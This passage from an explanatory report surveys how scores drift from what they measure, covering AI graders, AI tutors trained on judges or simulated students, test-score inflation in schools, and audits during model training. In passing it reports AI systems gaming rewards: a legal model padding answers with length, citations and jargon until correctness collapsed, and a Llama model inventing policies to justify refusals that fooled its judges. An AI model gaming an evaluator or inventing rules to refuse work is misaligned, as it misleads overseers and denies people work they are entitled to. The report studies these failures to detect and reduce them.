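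Length explains much of the disagreement. The graduate students gave about one extra point per 100 characters, so 22 more characters should have added 0.22 points, but the captions scored only 0.10 higher. At equal length, they were about 0.12 points worse. ChatGPT gave half a point per 100 characters, and the same calculation with its grades shows the captions were about 0.38 points worse. Almog and colleagues conclude that quality fell once length is held constant. That fairly describes the writing, but a longer caption can contain more useful detail, and an employer who trusted the human grades would have been no worse off.

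The graduate students gave pasted captions higher grades. When the researchers compared pasted and unpasted captions separately, the human grades no longer differed significantly between the ChatGPT group and the other group. The ChatGPT group's small advantage seems to have come from outside help, which may have included other AI tools. An employer may not mind where a caption came from, but a teacher might, because a school that sets an essay wants the pupil to write it.

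Schools and companies still have good reason to use AI graders. Grading all the captions by AI cost $11.67 and took a day of programming, while the graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480. Neither research team let people see their scores and adjust over weeks or months, so both measured only people's first reaction to an AI evaluator.

### Better drafts, but no better test results

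*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of AI feedback with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants in a university economics course. Students wrote two essays during the term, and for each they submitted a draft, received comments from a teaching assistant and handed in a revision.

In the researchers' system, FeedbackWriter, GPT-4o checked each draft against 35 rubric items, such as whether the student had explained that buyers and sellers both bear the burden of a tax. It then suggested comments, which the assistants could use, edit or ignore. Each assistant had these suggestions for one essay but not the other, so every student received both kinds of feedback.

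Average scores rose from 47% to 69% with AI-assisted comments and from 50% to 67% with ordinary ones. After adjusting for the quality of the first draft and other differences, Lu and colleagues estimate an advantage of 5 percentage points, or roughly two rubric items, for AI-assisted comments. They report this as 0.50 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 70th percentile.

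However, the same GPT-4o system suggested the comments and scored the drafts. Suppose it wrongly marks a point as missing from a draft. It suggests a comment, the student adds an obvious sentence, and the score rises, although the first draft was already fine. A human expert checked 60 essays and agreed with 84.6% of the scorer's judgments, which suggests that most of the scores were reasonable. But an overall agreement rate can't show whether the errors favoured essays that students had revised using the scorer's suggestions.

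With AI help, the assistants also wrote 286 words per essay, compared with 157 without it, and spent about as long grading. Some of the benefit may simply have come from getting more comments.

The trial included a check that didn't depend on GPT-4o, an optional quiz the day after the final deadline on the economics students had written about. People graded the quiz without knowing which comments each student had received. Students averaged 59% after AI-assisted comments and 56% after ordinary ones, which looks like a small gain.

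The difference probably comes from the mix of quizzes. The researchers estimate that scores on the second quiz were about 35 percentage points lower than on the first. The second quiz made up 59% of the quizzes taken after ordinary comments, but only 49% of those taken after AI-assisted ones. That alone would put the AI-assisted students about 3 points ahead. In the researchers' adjusted comparison, the AI-assisted students did 0.7 points worse, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

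This comparison holds the quality of the final draft constant, so it would hide any learning that came from AI comments improving the draft. But that hidden benefit would be tiny, since a draft that was 5 points better was associated with a quiz score less than half a point higher.

Better revisions therefore aren't yet evidence of lasting skill. A student can follow a comment about taxes without understanding taxes any better the next day. Lu and colleagues suggest that a single revision gives too little practice on each idea, and they may well be right. Their quiz also came too soon to measure what students would remember at the end of the year, and it didn't ask them to write a new essay without help.

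### Training a model to give feedback

That trial used only instructions to guide GPT-4o, and an assistant approved every comment. Developers can also train a model to give better feedback, but then they need a way to score that feedback.

Jin and colleagues trained an essay scorer that writes comments on an essay before scoring it. They found that rewarding only the accuracy of the score can make the comments worse, so they added a second reward for the comments themselves. A judge checks the comments against 166 yes-or-no items, covering things such as whether they cite evidence and whether they are true of the essay, and the reward is the share of items they satisfy.

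The balance between the two rewards depends on the marking scale, because the penalty for a wrong score is ten times the error divided by the scale's range. On an essay marked from 2 to 12, an error of one mark lowers the reward by 1 point, as much as failing all 166 items. The same error lowers it by 3.3 points on a scale from 0 to 3, but by only 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 60. Good comments therefore count for far more, relative to accurate scores, on assignments with wider scales. To save money, the system stops consulting the judge at most steps once the comments reach a set standard. Human raters preferred the resulting comments to those from the model trained only on scores, but no pupil used either kind to revise an essay.

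Any such judge depends on somebody's idea of good teaching. Petukhova and Kochmar (2026), in *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, asked four people to compare tutors' replies to pupils who had made mistakes in maths. The four agreed that a reply must first be correct, then identify the mistake, then guide the pupil step by step. They wanted tutors to withhold the answer at first but give it when hints had clearly failed. A fixed penalty for revealing answers would therefore be wrong for the pupils who were most stuck.

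A small reward model trained on examples of these qualities agreed with human preferences on 74% of pairs. Commercial language models prompted to make such comparisons agreed on 58% to 67%. The four people all had at least a master's degree in computer science or language processing. They were not the pupils, and their qualifications don't show that they were teachers, though they may still be good judges of tutoring.

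### A tutor trained on eight qualities

Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PEARL*, went on to train a maths tutor with this kind of reward. The tutor, an open model with 30 billion parameters, works through a problem with a simulated student. A judge reads the whole conversation and scores eight qualities, including accuracy, completeness, emotional support and whether the tutor gave away the answer. An unfinished conversation gets no credit for any of them. Training compares eight conversations about the same problem at a time.

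The first version of this training raised the judge's average score from 81.5 to 88.6 out of 100, but conversations grew from 6.8 rounds to 16.7. Conversations still lasted 15 rounds after two changes to how the rewards were combined. Chang and colleagues then added a length penalty, which shortened conversations to 6.9 rounds and raised the average score slightly, to 92.9.

The length penalty is small. In the top band of scores, a conversation ten rounds longer than the shortest finished one in its group gets 0.882 instead of 0.900. But training divides each difference by the spread of scores within the group. If all eight conversations are in the top band, their scores differ only because of length, and dividing by the small spread magnifies that difference. This probably explains why the penalty shortened the conversations by more than half.

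It is hard to say whether the long conversations were a case of drift, because the researchers had no real students to ask. The judge's score for guiding students with questions fell from 93.3 to 88.6 when the conversations got shorter. Some students would perhaps have benefited from the extra questions, and others would have lost patience.

A second evaluator, Gemini 3.1 Pro, played no part in the tutor's reward. The table shows some of the scores from both evaluators, before and after training.

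| Quality | Judge used in training | Outside evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.9 to 94.0 | 85.7 to 88.6 |
| Guiding with questions | 79.1 to 88.6 | 73.1 to 77.3 |
| Not giving away the answer | 63.8 to 89.3 | 41.1 to 76.5 |
| Encouraging reflection | 50.0 to 95.0 | 37.0 to 82.6 |
| Average of all eight | 79.6 to 92.9 | 69.1 to 84.2 |

On average, the outside evaluator's scores rose slightly more than those of the judge that trained the tutor, but for accuracy and guidance they rose less than half as much as the judge's. If the two scales are comparable, the capture index is about 0.5 for both, so there may be some drift that the good average doesn't show.

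The outside evaluator was also closely related to the training judge, which had learned from examples scored by Gemini 3 Pro. The two may share some errors, as the gold judge and the models that learned from it did in the experiment with invented policies. Better evidence comes from two experienced teachers, who compared conversations without knowing which tutor had produced them. They preferred the trained tutor to the original model 66% of the time and to GPT-5.1 43% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

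The teachers judged how well the tutor taught a simulated student, and no real pupil took part. Chang and colleagues leave the question of whether higher rewards lead to long-term learning to future work.

### Rewarding a tutor for its student's progress

A judge can mistake a lesson that sounds good for one that works. The student's improvement would be a more direct reward, but reinforcement learning needs far more lessons than volunteers could take, so researchers again use simulated students.

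*StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a chess tutor mainly for how much its explanations improved a simulated student's moves. Each example started with a position in which a real player had made a bad move. The tutor explained the mistake, the simulated student read the explanation and chose a new move, and a chess engine measured how much better the new move was. Two further scores could reduce the reward, one for departing from the intended teaching style and one for misdescribing the board.

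The simulated students were small language models trained on records of real games. Versions fitted to individual players predicted the player's move 51.5% of the time, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4 when the researchers asked it to imitate the player. These versions switched to the recommended move 91% of the time after reading a tutor's explanation, compared with 72% for GPT-5.4. The researchers trained the tutor with a general version fitted to many players.

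The 91% is a weaker result than it sounds because it measures how reliably the simulated student accepts good advice. In chess, a language model had written the explanations and the engine had supplied the recommended moves, but nobody had recorded what the real players would have done after reading them. A higher number therefore doesn't necessarily mean a more realistic student. If real players often misunderstand an explanation that the simulated student follows easily, the tutor gets full reward for advice that wouldn't help them.

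Eight chess players rated the tutors' explanations, giving 74 ratings for each tutor. Accuracy in the table is the share of explanations without a seriously misleading error, and the other two ratings run from 1 to 5.

| Tutor | Accuracy | Guidance | Fit to the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 75.7% | 2.99 | 2.80 |
| Trained with GPT-5.4 as the student | 71.6% | 3.08 | 2.42 |
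| Trained with StudentSim | 90.5% | 3.31 | 3.93 |

The tutor was less accurate after training with GPT-5.4 as the student. This could be drift, since a student that finds the right move anyway gives the tutor no incentive to explain it correctly. But the drop was three ratings out of 74, which could be chance.

StudentSim's advantage is much larger, though the simulated student may not account for all of it. Only that tutor was trained with the extra scores for describing the board correctly and following the intended style, which are close to what the raters judged under accuracy and fit. The guidance rating is a fairer test of the simulated student, and the two trained tutors differed by only 0.23 points on it. As with the maths tutor, the players judged the explanations, but nobody measured whether reading them improved anyone's chess.

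A simulated student can be much simpler than this. Tio, Sinha and Varakantham (2026), in *Hey Chat, Can You Teach Me?*, trained a program to decide which topic a tutor should teach next, using a student that is just a formula. If the student has mastered everything a topic depends on, then

chance of a good answer = n / k, up to a maximum of 1

where n is the number of exchanges on the topic so far and k is the number this student needs. If any earlier topic is missing, the chance is zero. With k at 4, the student has a 25% chance of a good answer after one exchange and always answers well after four. The program gets 10 points when the student masters the final topic and loses 0.1 for every other step.

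Because this student never forgets, going back to a topic the student has mastered only loses the program points, so the program has no reason to learn when a person would need revision. Tio and colleagues paired the program with a language model that did the teaching, and the combination brought students to mastery more often and faster than language models working alone. But another language model simulated those students, and the teaching model also judged whether their replies showed understanding.

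### Practice marks and an unaided exam

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested how well pupils did maths without AI after practising with it. Nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practised in one of three ways. One group had only their usual books and notes, a second could also use a chatbot based on GPT-4, and a third had a version of that chatbot with hints from teachers and instructions not to give away the answers. All of them then took an exam without AI.

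During practice, pupils using the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those without AI, and pupils using the tutoring version scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI. The tutoring version largely removed this harm, but its users did no better than the pupils who had practised without AI.

This experiment tested AI help, not AI grading, since no model's scores steered the pupils. It is relevant here because practice marks are an obvious choice of reward for training an AI tutor. A developer who relied on them would have concluded that both chatbots were much better than no AI, but one made pupils worse at working alone and the other made no measurable difference. A simulated student's improvement straight after an explanation is much the same kind of signal.

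The evidence is quite good at the start of the chain from evaluator to human learning and much thinner at the end.

| Link | Direct evidence |
|---|---|
| Expecting an AI evaluator changes what people do | Yes, from randomised experiments with applicants and paid workers |
| Training on a judge or simulated student changes how a tutor teaches | Yes, and teachers or chess players preferred the results to the original tutor |
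| AI-assisted feedback improves the work in hand | Yes, but the model behind the feedback also scored the work |
| The improvement lasts once the help is gone | Not found in the economics course or in the Turkish school |
| A better reward for the tutor leads to more learning by its pupils | Untested in these studies |

To test the last link, researchers would have to train two copies of a tutor that differ only in their reward, assign pupils to them at random, and examine the pupils some weeks later without either tutor's help.

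## Measurable signs of drift

Few schools or AI developers can run an experiment like that every time scores rise. Most have records of one learner and one evaluator, and they need to know whether a higher score still means what it used to. Several things in those records tend to change as a score drifts from its target, though all of them can also change for harmless reasons.

### Gains that an audit measure doesn't confirm

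The most direct sign is a score that rises faster than an audit measure of the same target. Suppose a school's maths scores rise by 0.30 standard deviations in two years, while its scores on an audit test rise by 0.12. The capture index is then

1 − 0.12 / 0.30 = 0.6

so the audit test fails to confirm 60% of the gain. If the audit test follows the target exactly, the missing 0.18 is drift. But pupils may not have tried hard on the audit test, or it may cover different maths.

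People also disagree about how much confirmation is enough. In *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems*, Koretz and Béguin (2010) describe an official panel that considered how to use NAEP to check state tests after the No Child Left Behind Act. The panel decided that "any amount of growth" on NAEP should count as confirmation. By that standard, the 0.12 in the example would confirm the whole 0.30. Koretz and Béguin object that the panel treated the design of the state test as if it were the target. A gain that appears in only one question format, for instance, is usually doubtful, because few people care about the format.

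A small comparison can miss a real gap or turn up one that is only luck. Suppose both tests have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.8. The difference between a pupil's two scores then has a variance of 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8, or 0.4. For an 80% chance of detecting an average gap of g at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pupils who must take both tests is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.4 / g²

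Detecting a gap of 0.1 requires 314 pupils. The same formula works for an AI model if both an evaluator and an audit measure score each answer. The table also shows the numbers for a weaker correlation of 0.5, where the variance of the difference is 1.

| Average gap | Pupils needed, correlation 0.8 | Pupils needed, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 97 | 242 |
| 0.10 | 314 | 784 |
| 0.05 | 1,255 | 3,136 |

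Earlier studies cited by Reardon and colleagues found an average two-year gap of 0.08 between state tests and NAEP. At a correlation of 0.8, detecting a gap that size takes 490 pupils, which is more than most schools have in one grade.

These figures assume that the two scales matched at the start. If a school has to measure the gap in two years with different pupils, it needs twice as many pupils in each year, or 628 for a gap of 0.1. Pupils in the same class also share a teacher, so their gaps tend to be similar. If a tenth of the variation in the gap lies between classes of 25, the school needs 3.4 times as many pupils (1 + 24 × 0.1). In AI training, the gaps for several answers to the same prompt also tend to be similar, which raises the number of answers needed.

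The capture index is harder to estimate than the gap. With 628 independent pupils in each year, the gap of 0.18 would be easy to detect, but the 95% interval for the index would run from about 0.33 to 0.87.

### Audit questions inside the live test

A good audit test is often unavailable. NAEP tests only three grades, and not every year, and pupils know it doesn't count. Koretz and Béguin therefore suggest putting audit questions into the high-stakes test itself, a design they call a self-monitoring assessment. The same pupils then answer both kinds of question on the same day, with the same reason to try.

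Some audit questions cover topics in the subject that the test usually leaves out. Others cover a familiar topic in an unfamiliar style. If a test always shows straight-line graphs that slope upwards, an audit question could use one that slopes downwards. In research that Koretz and Béguin cite on questions for an American graduate admission test, people did better on near copies of a question than on questions with the same maths in a different style.

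A widening gap between scores on familiar and novel questions is a sign of drift. Suppose pupils get 70% of the familiar questions and 60% of the novel ones right in the first year, then 82% and 64% two years later. The novel questions may be harder, which would explain the first-year gap of 10 points but not its growth to 18. The growth also has possible causes other than drift. Teachers may have improved their lessons on the familiar topics, and the novel topics may matter less than the test designers think.

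To measure the growth, the designers have to know the original gap, and high-stakes testing can hide it. Testing agencies repeat some questions to keep the scale steady, and they assume those questions stay equally difficult. If teachers drill students on that type of question and the share of right answers rises from 60% to 70%, the usual calculation treats the whole rise as greater ability and builds the inflation into the scale. Koretz and Béguin describe five designs that deal with this problem in different ways.

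| When audit questions enter the test | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| First year, same questions every year | The original gap is known | Designers can't yet know what teachers will exploit, and the questions lose their surprise |
| First year, several sets in rotation | The original gap is known, and coaching is harder | The sets must differ in the details that teachers could coach |
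| After two or more years | Designers can aim at patterns that teachers have found | Earlier inflation stays hidden |
| Some in the first year, more later | Later questions can go on the original scale | Takes up more of the test |
| Later, with a trial on pupils elsewhere | Designers can recover a common scale at any time | Costly, and the other pupils may not try or may follow a different curriculum |

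Koretz and Béguin expected the design with later audit questions to be one of the most common. It can't measure total inflation, but it can show where inflation is worse. An earlier Kentucky study compared new and reused questions in this way. In three of its four maths comparisons, new questions were relatively harder for pupils in schools with larger gains, though only modestly. There was no such relationship in reading.

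### Three trials in New York

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues (2016), in *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments*, tried the idea on New York State's maths tests in fourth, seventh and eighth grade. Scores on the state's tests had risen so much faster than its NAEP scores that officials had publicly called the state test scores misleading. The researchers therefore knew the scores were inflated and wanted to see whether audit questions could detect it.

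In one trial, the researchers put audit questions into a practice run of new test material, and the results of that run had no consequences for pupils. In another, they put up to four audit questions into each version of the live test. In the third, they used questions that the state had added, without their input, when it began to test parts of its curriculum it had always left out.

The researchers didn't know the original gap because the audit questions came late. Instead, they looked for a larger gap among pupils who had scored just below the "proficient" mark the year before, since schools had most reason to drill them. In fourth grade, they found it in all seven versions of the test that were reliable enough to analyse, and in six of the seven the result was very unlikely to be chance. In the third trial, the gap was also larger for fourth-graders from poor families, but only by about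 a third as much.

The results in the other grades were much weaker. Most of the seventh-grade audit questions were hardly more difficult than the ordinary ones, so they may have been too similar to reveal anything. The researchers had kept the changes small to avoid making the questions harder for unrelated reasons. In one grade, the state seems to have made its ordinary questions less predictable, which left less contrast to measure. A pupil's score on a handful of audit questions is also very noisy, and subtracting it from another score adds more noise.

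The fourth-grade result is encouraging, but drilling may not explain all of it. When audit questions are harder than the regular ones, the weakest pupils tend to get both kinds wrong and the strongest tend to get both right. Pupils in the middle, who may include those just below the proficient mark, then show the largest gap between the two kinds even if nobody has drilled them.

### Objections to audit questions

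*Issues With Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Sinharay, Haberman and Zwick, 2010), a reply published in the same year as the proposal, also discusses computerised adaptive tests, which choose each pupil's next question based on their earlier answers. Such a test needs a large and varied pool of questions. If the questions vary enough, teachers can predict less of the test, which reduces the need for separate audit questions. But a thousand questions in the same style would still be easy to coach pupils for. Koretz and Béguin had considered making the whole test unpredictable but thought it impractical, because it would take too many new questions and make results hard to compare between years.

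*Validate High Stakes Inferences by Designing Good Experiments, Not Audit Items* (Briggs, 2010) proposes experiments as the alternative to audit questions. For instance, an experiment could randomly assign schools to a test in the usual style or a new one, then compare their pupils on a third test. That would show what caused a gap, whereas audit questions only show that there is one. But a state can include audit questions every spring, and it can't run an experiment that often.

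Audit questions also have a political disadvantage, because they can cast doubt on a reported gain but can't make it larger. Koretz and Béguin point out that everyone in the system wants the largest possible gains, so few people have a reason to ask for audit questions.

An AI developer can keep a copy of the starting model, whereas a school can't bring back its pupils as they were before the test mattered. If somebody thinks of a good audit question halfway through training, the developer can put it to both the old copy and the current model, and so can still measure the original gap.

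### Wrong answers that the evaluator accepts

If an outside check can identify the wrong answers, developers can track the evaluator's false-positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers it accepts. This rate will rise if the learner is exploiting the evaluator. Developers have to keep the pass threshold fixed, because a stricter threshold would lower the rate without making the evaluator any better at telling right from wrong.

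The rate can also rise because the learner is improving. The hypothetical learner below answers 1,000 questions before and after training. It stops making most of its obvious mistakes but makes as many subtle ones as before, and the evaluator doesn't change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious mistakes | 400, of which 40 accepted | 100, of which 10 accepted |
| Subtle mistakes | 200, of which 120 accepted | 200, of which 120 accepted |
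| False-positive rate | 27% | 43% |
| Accepted mistakes per 1,000 answers | 160 | 130 |

The false-positive rate can rise sharply even when accuracy improves from 40% to 70% and fewer mistakes get through, so accepted mistakes are also worth recording as a share of all answers. In the most extreme of Haosen Wang's pairings of small models, that share rose from at most 62% of the learner's answers to about 98%, so a shift towards subtler mistakes can't explain that case.

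### Evaluators that stop agreeing

When there is no answer key, a second evaluator can score the same work. Two useful measures are the average difference between the two evaluators' scores and the correlation between them. If the learner has found a flaw in only one evaluator, that evaluator's average score should rise relative to the other's. The correlation may also fall, because some answers exploit the flaw more than others.

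*Unmonitored Online Exams* describes a university course in which 153 students took their final exam in person and 160 took it online the next year with nobody watching. Both groups had taken identical in-person exams during the term. The online scores were significantly higher. Results from the earlier exams correlated strongly with the in-person final but only weakly with the online one. The students weren't randomly assigned, but a stronger class would explain the higher scores but not the weak correlation. The most likely explanation is that some students got help, so the online exam no longer measured the same thing.

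The correlation between two evaluators' scores can also fall because the answers have improved. Suppose each evaluator's score is the answer's true quality plus an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the scores correlate at 1 / (1 + 0.25), or 0.8. If training removes the worst answers and the standard deviation of quality falls to 0.5, the correlation falls to 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.25), or 0.5. The evaluators are as accurate as before, but the answers now differ less in quality. Scoring a fixed set of old answers alongside the new ones helps to distinguish this effect from a change in the evaluators, because the scores of unchanged evaluators will correlate about as strongly as before on the old set.

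High agreement between judges is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. The Llama model that invented policies to justify its refusals fooled the judge that trained it, the gold judge and GPT-4.1, so comparing their scores would have given little sign of a problem.

### Bunching at a pass mark

Pupils' knowledge varies smoothly, so about as many should score one point below a pass mark as exactly on it. If far more land on the mark, somebody has probably changed some of the scores. Researchers check for this by counting the pupils at every score and comparing the counts near the pass mark with a smooth curve drawn through the rest.

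Pupils in New York must score at least 65 on the state's Regents exams to finish high school. A team led by the economist Thomas Dee examined New York City's results from 2004 to 2010. Stanford Graduate School of Education reports that pupils were five times as likely to score 65 as 64 in English, and 14 times as likely in history. According to Reason's *Failed Test* (2016), a decentralised grading system made it easy for teachers to nudge scores upwards.

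Suppose honest marking would have put 100 pupils on each score, and teachers raised only pupils with 64. Moving 67 of them up a point would leave 33 on 64 and put 167 on 65, a ratio of about five. A ratio of 14 would require moving 87. Teachers probably raised some lower scores too, so the true numbers will differ, but ratios this large did not come from just a few dishonest markers.

Other explanations need checking first. Many exams convert raw marks into a reported score, and the conversion can make one score common and the next one rare. Markers may also recheck papers that narrowly fail. Even if every correction is honest, the markers will find the errors that cost a pupil marks and miss the ones that helped.

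Bunching shows that somebody changed the scores, but not that the new scores are further from the target. According to Reason, teachers at some schools raised scores across the board, while those at others tended to help pupils who did worse on the exam than their school grades and behaviour suggested. Some of those pupils may have known enough to pass. But the exam was no longer an independent check on the teachers' opinion, and a histogram can't show which pupils deserved the 65 they were given.

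### Longer, more formatted and less varied answers

Length and formatting are the easiest signs to record, because a computer can count words, headings and citations without judging anything. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on yes-or-no legal questions. The reward was deliberately crude and depended only on citations, legal jargon and length. The table compares the model's answers on 320 new questions.

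| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Answers that gave a verdict | 90% | 11% |
| Correct answers | 50% | 7% |

The model had to put its verdict on the last line, and the system cut every answer off at 256 tokens. Because the reward kept rising for answers longer than that, the model usually reached the limit before giving a verdict. It gave one on about 35 questions and was right about 66% of the time, but that is too few questions to tell whether its reasoning had changed. A plot of answer lengths would have shown the problem early. The average was 250 tokens in the second half of training, so nearly all the answers were at or near the limit.

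Longer answers can also be better, so a useful check compares long and short answers to the same question on an audit measure, such as human ratings or an answer key. If they score equally on that measure but the evaluator scores the long ones higher, an increase in length is probably a sign of drift.

A more elaborate count isn't necessarily more informative. Sahoo and Shenk also tested whether the court case names in the model's citations looked plausible, and every name they extracted after training passed. But a plausible name may not belong to a real case, and only a search of a legal database would have shown whether the cases existed.

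A developer can also measure variety without a measure of quality, by sampling many answers to the same prompt and calculating the chance that two of them start the same way. In the earlier example of ten equally good openings for a poem, that chance is 10%. When training raises one opening's share to 23%, the chance rises only to 12%, but when the share reaches 94%, the chance is 88%. For longer texts, the developer can instead calculate the average similarity in meaning between pairs of answers.

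A drop in the variety of a system's answers is mainly a sign of narrowing, but it can also mean that wrong answers have disappeared. Developers should therefore measure variety only among answers that an outside check has accepted, much as a teacher might ask whether the good essays in a class have all begun to follow one plan.

### Automatic detectors and their false alarms

Nobody can watch every graph in every training run, so researchers have tried to detect drift automatically. Sahoo and Shenk calculated a running correlation between the reward and the correctness of the answers, expecting a value near 1 for a healthy reward. Theirs stayed around zero throughout and ended at −0.02. The detector correctly flagged the reward as bad, but it didn't detect drift, because the reward had never been related to correctness.

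They also calculated a "regret gap":

regret gap = gain in reward − α × gain in correctness

The number α converts correctness into units of reward. The researchers estimated it from the first tenth of training, assuming that reward and correctness rise together during that period. If the two are unrelated at first, however, α is close to zero, so the formula subtracts almost nothing for a genuine improvement and would raise a false alarm about a model that was getting better. In this run, the gap ended at 1.10 and correctness did not improve, so the alarm was justified.

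The measure of correctness was also flawed. It gave 1 point for a right verdict, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. Before training, 50% of the answers were right and 40% wrong, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% wrong, for an average of about 0.04. The average hardly moved because the model lost fewer points for mistakes as well as earning fewer for correct answers, so an audit measure that should have exposed the collapse did not. The collapse was clear from the share of answers with a verdict, which fell from 90% to 10.9%.

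*EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule for automatically stopping runs on computers that many customers share. The rule ends a run when its score on an outside evaluation falls twice in a row. All the runs were simulated, with no language model involved. A program generated curves for 200 jobs at a time and modelled the drifting ones on OpenAI's 2022 experiments. In the main test, 80% of the jobs were preference training, and each of those had a 60% chance of drifting.

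| Stopping rule | Drifting runs caught | Healthy runs stopped | Share of stopped runs that were drifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluation falls twice in a row | 99.3% | 1.5% | 98.3% |
| Training loss levels off | 38.3% | 24.7% | 57.0% |
| Stop all preference training halfway | 100% | 64.5% | 57.1% |

(The last rule stops fewer than 100% of healthy runs presumably because these include other kinds of training, which it leaves alone.)

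Stopping every preference training run is right 57.1% of the time because 57.1% of those runs drifted. The rule based on loss, the error that training tries to reduce, was right 57.0% of the time, no better than picking those runs at random. This result follows from the simulator's design, which made loss level off at about the same point in healthy and drifting runs. The simulator also made the outside score fall in drifting runs and rise, with some noise, in healthy ones. The experiment therefore shows that the rule based on the outside score copes with noise if real runs behave this way, but not how often they do.

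The simulation is more useful for deciding how often to check. By default, the outside evaluation was done after every 15% of a run, and stopping early saved 9.9% of the planned computing. Checking after every 5% saved 24%, and checking after every 30% saved less than 1%. Quality in the drifting runs peaked between 55% and 75% of the way through, so infrequent checks left little time to see two falls in a row. A rule that waited for four falls almost never stopped a run.

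False alarms matter more when drift is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs are drifting and the error rates stay the same. The rule based on outside evaluation would stop about 50 drifting runs and 14 healthy ones. The rule based on loss would stop about 19 drifting runs and 235 healthy ones, so users would soon learn to ignore it.

Even a perfect version of the outside-evaluation rule would miss a lot of drift, because it detects only drops in quality. In the school example, the audit score rose by 0.12, so the rule would not have detected the drift, even though 60% of the reported gain was unconfirmed.

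Researchers developed a statistical method for finding Chicago classrooms where somebody had probably cheated on the city's exams. Education Next's *To Catch a Cheat* reports that they worked with the school system in 2002 to retest pupils, and that the results strongly supported the method. Retesting is a more demanding test of a detector than simulation because it can reveal errors the designers didn't anticipate, while a simulator contains only the kinds of drift its programmers thought of.

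### Why every sign needs an outside measure

We can't tell from a score alone how much of it is due to learning and how much to drift. Collecting more scores from the same evaluator only makes the estimate of their combined effect more precise.

Studying a model's outputs closely is not enough to tell whether it has drifted. Suppose two companies have identical training records, which show that answers have become 50% longer and scores have risen. One company's customers want detailed reports, and the other's want quick replies. The first company's model has improved and the second's has drifted, but someone would have to ask the customers to find that out.

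Bunching at the pass mark of 65 is convincing without a second test, but only because we know from other sources that pupils' ability doesn't jump there. We still need another measure to find out what the pupils on 65 know.

The table ranks the signs by how directly they bear on the target.

| Sign | What drift would look like | What else could cause it | Outside measure needed |
|---|---|---|---|
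| Score gain exceeds audit gain | Capture index well above 0 | Different content, low effort on the audit | A second measure of the same target |
| Rising false-positive rate | More wrong answers accepted at a fixed threshold | Only subtle mistakes remain | Checked answers |
| Familiar and novel questions diverge | A gap that widens over time | Better teaching of familiar topics, less relevant novel ones | Novel questions and their original difficulty |
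| Evaluators disagree more | One average pulls ahead, or the correlation falls | Less variation in quality | An evaluator with different flaws |
| Bunching at a pass mark | Too many scores on the mark, too few just below | Score conversion, second looks at narrow fails | A retest or independent marking |
| Longer or more formatted answers | Growth that raises the score but not quality | Harder questions, fuller answers | Ratings of long and short answers to the same question |
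| Falling variety | Good alternatives disappear | Wrong answers disappear | A check on which answers are good |

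## What slows drift: audits, unpredictable scoring and separate examiners

Schools and developers can also slow drift by letting an outside measure decide some of the rewards. Outside checks usually cost far more than ordinary scoring, so a remedy that needs many of them may be too expensive.

### Frequent mild audits and rare severe ones

Wang, Du and colleagues, who measured how much of a learner's reward was unearned, also tested whether audits would reduce it. They used the Qwen learner with the Qwen reward model and checked a random sample of its answers during training. Unchecked answers got their usual score. An audited answer got

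gold reward − F × (unearned reward above a tolerance)

Unearned reward is the score minus the gold reward. The researchers set the tolerance so that 90% of the starting model's answers had unearned reward below it. F sets the size of the fine.

Suppose an answer scores 2.0, its gold reward is 1.0, and the tolerance is 0.4. The unearned reward exceeds the tolerance by 0.6. An audit cuts the answer's reward from 2.0 to −29 if F is 50, and to −2 if F is 5. If the severe audits hit 2% of answers and the mild ones 20%, the average fine is 0.6 either way. The economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime predicts that both would deter equally well.

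The win rate in the table is how often two language-model judges from an unrelated family preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's, on 300 prompts. The researchers needed these judges because the gold reward was now part of the training.

| Condition | Answers audited | F | Win rate | Capture index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | – | 66.6% | 0.41 |
| Rare, severe audits | 2% | 50 | 67.2% | 0.20 |
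| Medium audits | 5% | 20 | 70.9% | 0.21 |
| Frequent, mild audits | 20% | 5 | 71.4% | 0.11 |
| Gold reward replaces score, no fine | 5% | 0 | 68.0% | 0.37 |
| Targeted audits | 8.2% | 20 | 73.1% | 0.05 |
| Gold reward for every answer | 100% | 0 | 75.7% | −0.26 |

With the average fine held constant, the win rate rose by about 4 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the audit rate (95% interval 1.6 to 6.5). Most of that rise came between audit rates of 2% and 5%, so rates much above 5% may not be worthwhile.

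Rare fines probably work badly because they make the training signal erratic. For an answer one unit over the tolerance, the standard deviation of the fine is 7 when the audit rate is 2% and 2 when it is 20%. The learner wrote eight answers to each prompt, and at the 2% rate about 85% of these groups contained no audited answer. In most of the others, one answer got a very large fine while similar answers in the group got none.

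Rare, severe audits halved the capture index, but the judges saw almost no improvement in the answers. The gold reward ended at nearly the same level as without audits, so the index fell mainly because the training score rose less.

Frequent audits also replace more scores with the gold reward, which could improve answers without any deterrence. At the 5% audit rate, replacing scores without a fine raised the win rate by 1.4 points, compared with 4.3 points with one. The researchers conclude that deterrence caused most of the gain. But they didn't repeat this check at the 20% rate, where scores are replaced four times as often and the replacement could explain more of the gain.

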